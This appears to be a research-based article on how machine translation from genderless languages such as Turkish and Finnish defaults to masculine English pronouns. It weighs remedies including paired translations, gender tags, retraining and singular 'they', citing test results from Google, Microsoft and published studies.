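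In a museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors who knew no Spanish failed to notice errors in English translations. This evidence applies here only by analogy, because the visitors couldn't check the source, while an author with little English can read the source but can't check the translation.

Such authors can check the English by back-translation, which means translating it into the original language again to see whether it still makes sense. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often use this method, though researchers disagree about how sound it is. It does not reveal a wrong pronoun in languages like Turkish. "He is a good doctor" and "She is a good doctor" both become *O iyi bir doktor*, so the author sees her original sentence again and concludes that the translation is correct.

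Back-translation is somewhat more useful in Spanish. A woman who wrote *Es una buena médica* and got back *Es un buen médico* would have reason to suspect an error. But the English might correctly say "she", and the system might have introduced the masculine only when translating back into Spanish.

### Adding gender to the source

An author who knows about the masculine default can try to prevent it by changing the text before translating it. In Spanish, this can be as simple as writing *Ella recibió el Premio Nobel* instead of *Recibió el Premio Nobel*. The added *ella* ("she") is slightly emphatic but ordinary Spanish. Turkish and Finnish have no gendered pronouns, so authors cannot make this change in those languages.

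The table shows four ways to change a short Turkish text about Deniz, a woman with a unisex name. The English versions are invented examples of what each change is meant to achieve, not output from a translation system.

| Change | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | *Deniz bir doktor. Hastaları onu seviyor. Geçen yıl bir kitap yazdı.* | Deniz is a doctor. His patients love him. Last year he wrote a book. |
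| Name the gender | *Deniz bir kadın doktor. Hastaları onu seviyor. Geçen yıl bir kitap yazdı.* | Deniz is a woman doctor. Her patients love her. Last year she wrote a book. |
| Repeat the name | *Deniz bir doktor. Deniz'in hastaları Deniz'i seviyor. Deniz geçen yıl bir kitap yazdı.* | Deniz is a doctor. Deniz's patients love Deniz. Deniz wrote a book last year. |
| Add a pronoun note | *Deniz (İngilizce zamiri: she) bir doktor. Hastaları onu seviyor. Geçen yıl bir kitap yazdı.* | Deniz (English pronoun: she) is a doctor. Her patients love her. Last year she wrote a book. |
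| Instruct a language model | Unchanged, with a separate request to use "she" for Deniz | Deniz is a doctor. Her patients love her. Last year she wrote a book. |

Adding *kadın* ("woman") gets the pronouns right but shifts the text's focus from Deniz being a doctor to her being a woman doctor, as if that were unusual. A man called Deniz wouldn't need to write *erkek doktor* ("man doctor") to get "he". Translation systems also specify women's gender more often than men's when working from English into Turkish. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) found that they left out the gender of male subjects in 47.7% of cases but of female subjects in 25%.

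A kinship word can be less conspicuous. *Üç çocuk annesi Deniz bir doktor* ("Deniz, a mother of three, is a doctor") is natural Turkish, but it brings her family into a text about her work, and it works only for women with children.

Turkish writers do use gendered nouns when they need to distinguish a man from a woman. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* gives the example *Kadın televizyon izlerken adam piyano çalıyor*, literally "The man plays piano while the woman watches TV". If readers already know the two people, a natural English translation is "He plays piano while she watches TV", where the pronouns do much the same job as the Turkish nouns. A profile of one doctor has no second person to distinguish her from, so a gendered noun looks out of place.

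Repeating the name avoids pronouns, so it works for people of any gender and reveals nothing new about Deniz. But it makes the writing clumsy in both languages. Turkish verbs don't need a subject, so a reader might wonder why the name keeps appearing, or whether there are two people called Deniz. A translation system may also replace some of the names with "he" to make the English more fluent.

The pronoun note is precise, and it is the only change to the Turkish that lets the author request "they" or a neopronoun. But it is meant for the software and is of no use to Turkish readers, so the author must either keep two copies of the text or delete the note afterwards. The author must also find and delete the note's translation in the English.

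Instructing a language model is the least intrusive option because the author doesn't have to change the Turkish. Dedicated translation systems can work in a similar way if their developers allow it. Rarrick and colleagues describe an earlier approach in which adding a tag before *O bir doktor* prompts the system to produce "She is a doctor". Both methods require the author to know about the problem first, which Savoldi and colleagues gave as one reason for leaving instructions to language models out of their experiment. The next section covers how well such instructions work.

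General advice on writing for machine translation may also conflict with these methods. Savoldi and colleagues mention short sentences as a common way to avoid errors. But if an author splits a long sentence in two, the word that shows the person's gender may end up in one sentence and the pronoun in the other, and a system that translates each sentence separately can't connect them.

### When the system ignores the added words

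Even an author who accepts these changes can't be sure they will work. In *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?*, Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2022) tested the effect of adding a sentence about the gender of a worker mentioned in the sentence to be translated. They wrote 87 templates for the added sentence and used two open systems to translate from English into German, French and Spanish. The original sentences already contained a pronoun such as "her", so the added sentence repeated a clue to the worker's gender.

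When Sharma and colleagues averaged over all the templates, accuracy changed by −3.8 to +9.8 percentage points, depending on the system, language and test set, with a mean improvement of about 3.5 points. Results were much better when a program tried one template after another until the translation had the right gender. On one standard test, this raised a system's accuracy in German from 61% to 82%. But an author who can't read the translation can't tell when to stop trying, and no template worked for 30% to 62% of the sentences that were wrong at first.

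Context helps more when developers train a system to use it, though it helps some women more than others. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2024) compared systems that translate each sentence alone with systems that also use the sentence before it. In translation from English, the added context raised the share of women whose occupations were correctly translated in the feminine from 5% to 23% in German and from 9% to 30% in French. In a test of which of two supplied German translations the system scored higher, the gain was 39 points for women in jobs associated with women and 22 points for women in jobs associated with men.

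Adding an earlier sentence that doesn't show gender can make the error more frequent. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested this with parliamentary text translated from Basque, a genderless language, into Spanish. Without context, the system preferred the correct feminine version 10% of the time. With the previous Basque sentence, which gave no clue to gender, this fell to 2%, while accuracy for men rose from 90% to 98%. With an equally uninformative sentence from a TED talk, the feminine figure was 12%, so the parliamentary language probably pushed the system toward masculine forms. An author who adds background about a woman's career in politics or engineering could therefore strengthen the default, unless the new text also says that she is a woman.

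Women in jobs that go against gender stereotypes also have to rely on pronouns that systems are more likely to ignore in their case. Every sentence in English-to-Italian tests by Manna and colleagues contained "she" or "her", but the translation model TowerInstruct used the feminine for 65% of women in jobs that fitted the stereotype and 41% of women in jobs that went against it.

Newer models follow clues about gender more reliably, but this mainly helps authors who add such clues. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* tested a later model, TowerPlus, on pairs of English sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". It translated both sentences correctly in 64% of the pairs in Italian, 71% in French, 80% in German and 87% in Spanish. But when the English had "they", the model still used the masculine for 89% to 93% of the people whose gender it marked.

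The same study offers a partial explanation. The researchers switched off up to 20 of the attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) that responded most to the pronoun. Feminine translations got worse, while masculine ones were largely unaffected. This fits the idea that the model defaults to the masculine and needs a signal to correct it. If that signal is weak or missing, the translation is masculine, whatever the author has added.

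All of these results are for translation into languages with grammatical gender, where the system has to use the clue to choose a noun's gender. Choosing an English pronoun may be easier. In Zahraei and Emami's test, which covers translation into English, GPT-4 usually followed the clues in the context, even though they required some reasoning. It might follow an explicit word such as *kadın* ("woman") even more often.

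### What disclosure can cost

A Turkish or Finnish author can write a biography without revealing the subject's gender. A woman applying for a job might prefer this, so that the employer judges her work before learning her gender. If the English translation calls her "he", she has to either state her gender or let the employer believe she is a man. Men face the same choice in principle, but the translation is correct for them if they do nothing.

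The choice is harder for a non-binary author. Saying they are a man or a woman would be false, and asking for "they" can reveal their gender to an employer, a government office or relatives they haven't told. Anyone who reads the Turkish text can see the note *İngilizce zamiri: they*, whereas the Turkish pronoun *o* doesn't indicate gender. Putting the request in an instruction to a language model hides it from Turkish readers, but the company that runs the model receives it, and "they" in the English text may still lead readers to ask about the author's gender. There seems to be no research on how often the risk of disclosure deters people from correcting a translation.

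An author can disclose less by repeating the name, or by telling the model to use "they" for everyone in the text, which doesn't single anybody out. Using "they" for everyone can misgender other people in the text who use "he" or "she", so it suits a text about one person better than one about several.

### Authors who sound older and more male

Correcting every pronoun may still leave a translation that sounds unlike its author. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, studied this with about 400 customer reviews in each of five languages: Dutch, French, German, Italian and US English. Women and men wrote equal numbers of reviews in every language except Italian, where women wrote 48%. Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated the English reviews into the other four languages and the rest into English.

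Hovy and colleagues then trained a program for each language to predict a reviewer's gender from short strings of letters, and applied these programs to the originals and the translations. If translation preserved the style, the share of reviews attributed to women should have stayed about the same.

| Translated into English from | Original | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
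| Italian | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
| Dutch | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| French | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |

German reviews sounded clearly more male when translated into English, as did Italian reviews translated by any system but Bing. The differences for Dutch were not statistically significant, and French reviews hardly changed. English reviews sounded more male when any of the three systems translated them into Dutch, or when DeepL translated them into Italian. In German they sounded more female, with 58% or 59% attributed to women. Translation into English also made reviewers seem older, mainly because the program put too many of them in their fifties.

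The German results raise doubt about whether a general preference for masculine language is the cause, because that preference should make reviews sound more male in both directions of translation, but here the effect reversed. The reversal may partly reflect a stable difference between German and English style, so that a literal translation from German contains features more common in men's English. Hovy and colleagues suggest that the two German results may be mirror images of each other.

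In this study, "sounding male" means that a program guessed "male". The program was only moderately accurate, scoring between 0.62 and 0.66, where random guessing would score about 0.5. No human readers took part, so it is unknown whether they would notice a difference.

If readers do notice, none of the methods above can help the author. *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation*, a later book chapter on the same experiment, points out that style carries information about an author's identity. A reviewer who writes "I" throughout has no wrong pronoun to replace. She would have to identify and change the words that make her sound like somebody else, in a language she may have needed the software to write.

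## Remedies and how well they work

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing two English translations of some Turkish sentences. Typing *o bir doktor* produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor", as Kuczmarski announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (2018).

One of four remedies for the masculine default in English output is to show several versions of the translation. The remedies differ in what they change and in who does the extra work.

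| Remedy | What changes | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Several versions | The system shows "she", "he" and sometimes "they" | The user, who has to choose |
| "They" | The system writes "they" when the source leaves gender open | The reader, if "they" is unclear |
| Retraining | The model learns from new examples | The developer |
| Tag or instruction | Somebody tells the system the person's gender | Whoever supplies the gender |

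### Two versions in Google Translate

The 2018 system worked in three steps, which Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes.

Google first had to recognise sentences that leave gender open. A list of pronouns wasn't enough, because Turkish often leaves the pronoun out. *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?", but it contains no word for "she" or "he". Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of sentences that people had rated. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries could have both a feminine and a masculine translation.

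Google's system then translated the sentence twice, once with a tag requesting the feminine and once with one requesting the masculine. Google's engineers had trained it on text sorted by whether the English contained feminine words, masculine words or neither. It produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

Finally, the system compared the two translations and showed both only if they were identical apart from gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw a single default translation. This check was so strict that only about 60% of eligible queries, or roughly 6% of all Turkish queries, got two versions.

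In April 2020, Google replaced this method with gender rewriting. The system translated the sentence once, and a second model changed "he" to "she" or the reverse. Because the second translation started from the first, the two translations were less likely to differ in other ways. To train the rewriting model, Google's engineers swapped the gendered pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. "Her" can become "him" or "his", so they used a language model to choose between them.

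Johnson reported that Google Translate's 2020 method reduced bias by 95% for Turkish, compared with 60% for the 2018 method. "Bias" here means choosing a gender that the source does not specify. The reduction was at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, which Google added at the same time. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

The improvements are large, but by this measure the problem is solved once "she" and "he" both appear. Neither version is right for a non-binary person who uses "they". Kuczmarski wrote in 2018 that Google was already thinking about non-binary gender, but Google's help page still describes only feminine and masculine versions.

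Showing two translations with different pronouns is most useful to readers who know whom the text is about and can read enough English to choose between them. Readers who don't know the person can't choose, but they learn that the source doesn't specify the person's gender, which a single translation with "he" would hide.

### What the services do in 2026

According to Google's help page, users can get two translations of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. The page doesn't list the languages, and the feature doesn't work with every part of Google Translate.

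These limits may explain why Savoldi and colleagues still got "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" from Finnish in February 2025, almost five years after Google announced paired results for that language. Their text had two sentences about two people. The feature isn't designed for longer texts such as news articles and biographies, where a wrong pronoun is most likely to mislead someone.

Google has since changed the technology behind the service, introducing its newest Gemini language model on 12 December 2025, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) describes a feature that suggests alternative translations and lets users ask about them, at first in the app in the United States and India. The announcement uses the idiom "It's raining cats and dogs" as its example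 and doesn't mention gender. In April 2026, Google added that people could use this feature to provide context. A user could presumably write that the doctor is a woman, but there seems to be no published test of how well this works.

Microsoft has two features for handling gender in translation. The first, described on its *Bing Search* page and introduced in March 2023, offers feminine and masculine versions of translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian, so it doesn't help with translation into English. The second is a gender setting in Azure Translator, a service for software developers. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) announced in June that the setting was generally available, but only for translation by a language model.

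Microsoft's *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, the documentation for the trial version, says developers can set the gender of a translation to "female", "male" or "neutral". If they choose nothing and the source is neutral, the translation should be neutral too, or take a random gender if the target language has no neutral term. English has "they", so the Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* should become something like "They are a doctor". Microsoft expects this behavior but gives no accuracy figures, and all the examples in the documentation are translations from English.

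The most recent evidence covered here on DeepL's English output is the Finnish check from February 2025, which is too small and too old to show what DeepL does now. Savoldi and colleagues reported that DeepL also offered alternatives for some simple sentences.

There also seems to be no published 2026 test of how leading chat models translate Turkish, Finnish or Persian into English. The nearest evidence is *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and other systems on 1,827 Basque sentences. Their Spanish and French translations systematically favored masculine forms. This may not hold for English, where a model can avoid the choice by writing "they".

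### Rewriting one translation into three

Google's paired results leave out "they", and the company has published little about the sentences it tested. *GATE X-E*, Microsoft's 2024 test set, allows a closer look at rewriting. It has 1,259 to 1,832 examples for each of four source languages, taken from material such as film subtitles, talks and parliamentary speeches.

Rewriting a translation can be hard. "He asked his sister if she would visit" has nine valid versions if the Turkish has only *kardeş* ("sibling"), but three if it has *kız kardeş* ("sister"). The English is identical in both cases, so a rewriting system has to check the Turkish to find out whether "sister" can change. It also has to work out that "she" refers to the sister.

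Rarrick and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source sentence, its English translation, step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They asked it for all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral versions, changing only the gender of people whose gender the source doesn't state. Offering just three versions keeps the list short but leaves out translations that mix genders, such as "She asked her brother if he would visit."

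The table shows how often GPT-4's answer exactly matched the human version when the original translation was masculine. The last column covers sentences whose source states everyone's gender, so the feminine and masculine versions should both have been unchanged from the original translation.

| Source language | "He" to "she", pronouns only | "He" to "they", pronouns only | To feminine, with gendered nouns | To neutral, with gendered nouns | Correctly left unchanged |
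|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96% | 99% | 60% | 63% | 87% |
| Finnish | 97% | 98% | 54% | 57% | 89% |
| Hungarian | 96% | 98% | 68% | 76% | 84% |
| Persian | 99% | 98% | 68% | 55% | 54% |

The problem is close to solved when only pronouns have to change. Rewriting was 96% to 99% accurate for English translations that used one gender throughout, whether masculine or feminine, and 92% to 98% accurate for those with both "he" and "she". These source languages have no gendered pronouns, so if the English shows gender only in its pronouns, the translation system almost certainly added it. As *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* explains, a program can then rewrite the English without looking at the source.

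With gendered nouns, most results were between 50% and 80%. The scoring understates some of them. Many Finnish examples come from the European Parliament, and GPT-4 lost a point for writing "Ms. Müller" where the human version had "Mrs. Müller". This contributed to the lowest score, 34%, which was on the task of making Finnish sentences with both genders all feminine.

But a Turkish annotator who checked the answers that didn't match found that many were real mistakes. In feminine and masculine rewrites with gendered nouns, more than half of the errors were nouns that GPT-4 failed to change, and over a third were pronouns it missed, mostly possessives. Missing a possessive can turn "He ate his lunch" into "She ate his lunch", which suggests that the lunch was someone else's.

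The results in the last column matter most to women whose gender is stated in the source. In 46% of Persian sentences that state a person's gender, GPT-4 changed at least one version that it should have left alone. In Turkish, all such errors in the feminine and masculine versions were unnecessary pronoun changes. A rewriting system that changes "My mother read her book" to "My mother read his book" introduces the kind of error it is meant to prevent.

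### Retraining on Translate-with-Care

A retrained model needs no choice or instruction from the user. Zahraei and Emami retrained mBART-50, an open translation model that did badly on their Translate-with-Care test, where each item mentions a man and a woman. They took 1,810 items with personal names and varied the word order, punctuation and sentence structure to make 5,430 training examples. They trained one version on Turkish, Persian and Indonesian, and another on Indonesian alone.

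| System | Accuracy on the 1,914 test items |
|---|---|
| mBART-50, retrained on three languages | 87.6% |
| mBART-50, retrained on Indonesian | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 | 35.4% |
| Google Translate | 22.8% |

The small retrained model scored 87.6% to GPT-4's 35.4% because it did far better on items where the context doesn't settle the pronoun and the test accepts only "one". It used a neutral pronoun in 93% of the items that might invite a stereotype, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4, though this count leaves out "they". GPT-4 was still slightly ahead on items where the context settles the pronoun, so the overall gap doesn't mean that the small model had become much better at working out who is who.

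Even so, some of the improvement was in reasoning. The retrained model correctly used "he" for the uncle who cooks in zero gravity, which GPT-4 and Google Translate got wrong. Training on Indonesian alone doubled mBART-50's accuracy on reasoning items across the six languages. The model trained on three languages also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in its training examples. A developer might therefore not need new examples for every genderless language.

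Zahraei and Emami also measured how the retraining affected ordinary translation, using 1,497 general sentences. BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation, fell from 0.15 to 0.13 in its usual four-word version. They call the overall loss slight, but COMET, a score from a trained model, fell by 0.14 to 0.21 in all six languages. For Turkish it went from 0.07 to −0.11. The loss would affect everyone who uses the model, including people translating texts that don't mention anyone's gender.

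A developer could probably reduce the loss by mixing ordinary sentences into the training examples. The short, similar sentences about pairs of people may have trained the model to produce patterns that don't suit other texts, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Whether "one is happy" is acceptable English

The model's new tendency to write "one" is also a problem. The reference translation of a Turkish item about two children is "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy." This is grammatical if "one" is short for "one of them". But unlike the Turkish pronoun *o*, it draws attention to the fact that the writer hasn't said which child is happy, and it may suggest that the other child is unhappy.

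When a text mentions only one person, the pronoun "one" can't refer to them. "Deniz is a doctor. One wrote a book last year" is not acceptable English, because nothing connects "one" to Deniz. On its own, "One is happy" means that people in general are happy, or sounds like an exaggerated upper-class way of saying "I am happy". Zahraei and Emami accept that their neutral translations can be less fluent, and consider this worthwhile to avoid stereotypes.

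This drawback is avoidable in English. "One of them is happy" would be just as neutral in the sentence about the children, and "they" would work in the one about Deniz. The experiment still shows that a few thousand examples can train a model to stop guessing gender. No published experiment seems to have done the same with "they" for translation into English.

### Supplying gender as a tag or instruction

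Google's 2018 system is the best evidence that gender tags work for English output, because 99% of its translations were in the requested gender. But the system added both tags itself and showed both results. To show only the correct one, it would need someone to supply the person's gender.

Most other tests of tags are on translation from English. Vanmassenhove and colleagues added a tag for the speaker's gender to the start of each sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President", and trained systems for ten target languages. The tag helps systems choose French word endings, but it would do little for translation into English, which rarely shows the speaker's gender.

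A tag can also affect the wrong person. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020), by Saunders and colleagues, found that in sentences about several people, a gender tag could make the system more likely to give them all the same gender. The researchers also tried tags for new neutral forms in German and Spanish. The tags clearly helped, but the best system chose the right gender form for only 56.5% of the people.

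Azure Translator's setting could cause a similar problem, because a developer can choose only one gender per target language in each request, even if the text mentions several people. According to Microsoft's documentation, the setting also overrides the source. If someone is explicitly a woman in the source and the developer has chosen "male", the expected translation is masculine. An app that sent "male" with every request would therefore make the masculine default stronger than it is without the setting.

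Language models can take specific instructions in ordinary words, such as "use 'she' for Deniz and 'he' for her brother". In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) prompted Llama, an open language model, for feminine and masculine translations into languages with grammatical gender. Its accuracy and gender bias were similar to those of NLLB, a dedicated translation system. So instructions gave users more control but didn't remove the bias.

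Asking a system for alternative translations may not produce a feminine version. According to *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, ChatGPT often left out the feminine when asked for alternatives from English into Italian. A user who believes the list is complete may be worse off than one who knows the system guessed the gender.

Instructions that help one group can cause errors for another. When Jourdan and colleagues added instructions about inclusive language for translating English into French, scores generally rose for inclusive sentences but fell for sentences about women and men, more steeply for men.

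Developers can also lose this kind of control by accident. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) examines the effects of training a general language model further for translation. Common methods of preventing the model from forgetting other skills did not preserve its ability to follow instructions about how to translate. One instruction tested was to refer to a person as male or female throughout. The sentences for it came from MT-GenEval, a test set for translation from English, so the size of the effect on English pronouns is unknown.

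The main objection to tags and instructions is that users must first know about the masculine default. Even then, readers of a translated article usually can't supply the gender, because they may not know whether a doctor it mentions is a woman.

Developers can spare users some of the work of specifying gender. A hospital that translates letters about its patients could ask each patient which English pronoun to use, then include the answer with every request. A standing instruction to write "they" unless the source states a gender would also work for people whose gender the user doesn't know. Developers only have to write it once, but it relies on the model recognising when the source states a gender.

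### "They" as the standard translation

The advantage of "they" is that it adds no information about gender. If 100 Turkish sentences described 50 men who use "he", 45 women who use "she" and five non-binary people who use "they", a system that always writes "he" would give 50 people the wrong pronoun. A system that always writes "they" would use the preferred pronoun for only five, but it wouldn't present anyone as a gender they are not.

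Gender-neutral translation doesn't require the user to choose a version, and it works in long documents, where a list of alternatives would quickly become unmanageable. Neutral English is easier to write than neutral Spanish or Czech. Dawkins and colleagues point out that English has singular "they" and common neutral nouns such as "sibling" and "spouse", so a translator can avoid gender with few changes.

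When only the pronouns in a translation show gender, making it neutral poses little technical difficulty, since GPT-4 correctly changed "he" to "they" 98% or 99% of the time. A translation service could rewrite its own output this way and show the neutral version first.

The more serious difficulty is that "they" can read as plural. In the neutral version of the sentence about the sibling, "They asked their sibling if they would visit", it is unclear how many people asked, and whether the visitor would be the sibling, the person asking or both. ChatGPT also translated "they" as plural when Ghosh and Caliskan had it translate English sentences into Bengali, so a neutral English translation could lead to another error if somebody translated it into a third language.

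A good translator can often avoid the ambiguity of singular "they" by repeating a name or noun. In one Finnish test item, a duke and duchess are on tour and *hän* likes photography. "They like photography" would mean that both do, while "one of them likes photography" makes clear that only one does. Translation systems would have to learn to do this, and "they" would still be awkward in some sentences about several people.

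"They" is also the wrong standard when the source states that someone is a woman. Translating *Es una buena médica* as "They are a good doctor" omits the doctor's gender, which the Spanish specifies. This is less misleading than "he", but it still makes a woman less visible. Schiebinger's translated interviews, which described her as a man, would still not identify her as a woman if they used "they".

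Dawkins and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research that a translation should stay neutral if the source leaves a person's gender open and use the person's gender if the source gives it. Both parts of the rule apply to a Turkish sentence in *GATE X-E*, *Babası vasiyetinde arabayı ona bıraktı*, which becomes "Their father left them the car in his will". *Baba* means "father", so "his" is correct, but nothing indicates the gender of the person who got the car.

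Following the rule is harder than writing "they" everywhere. When the source stated everyone's gender, GPT-4's neutral version matched the original in 80% to 88% of Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish sentences, but in only 53% of Persian ones. Many of the mismatches only changed a pronoun, as in "the man has something under their coat". Counting those as correct raises the figures to between 91% and 95%, but they are the mistakes that matter here, because they replace a pronoun that the source supports.

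When a source about one person leaves their gender open, "they" is still the best available standard translation. Readers may take it as plural, but they can often work out the meaning from the rest of the text, whereas nothing in the text shows that "he" was a guess. The system could also offer "she" and "he" as alternatives for users who know the person. When the source states the gender, the system should use it, which requires finding the clues that systems in earlier tests often missed.
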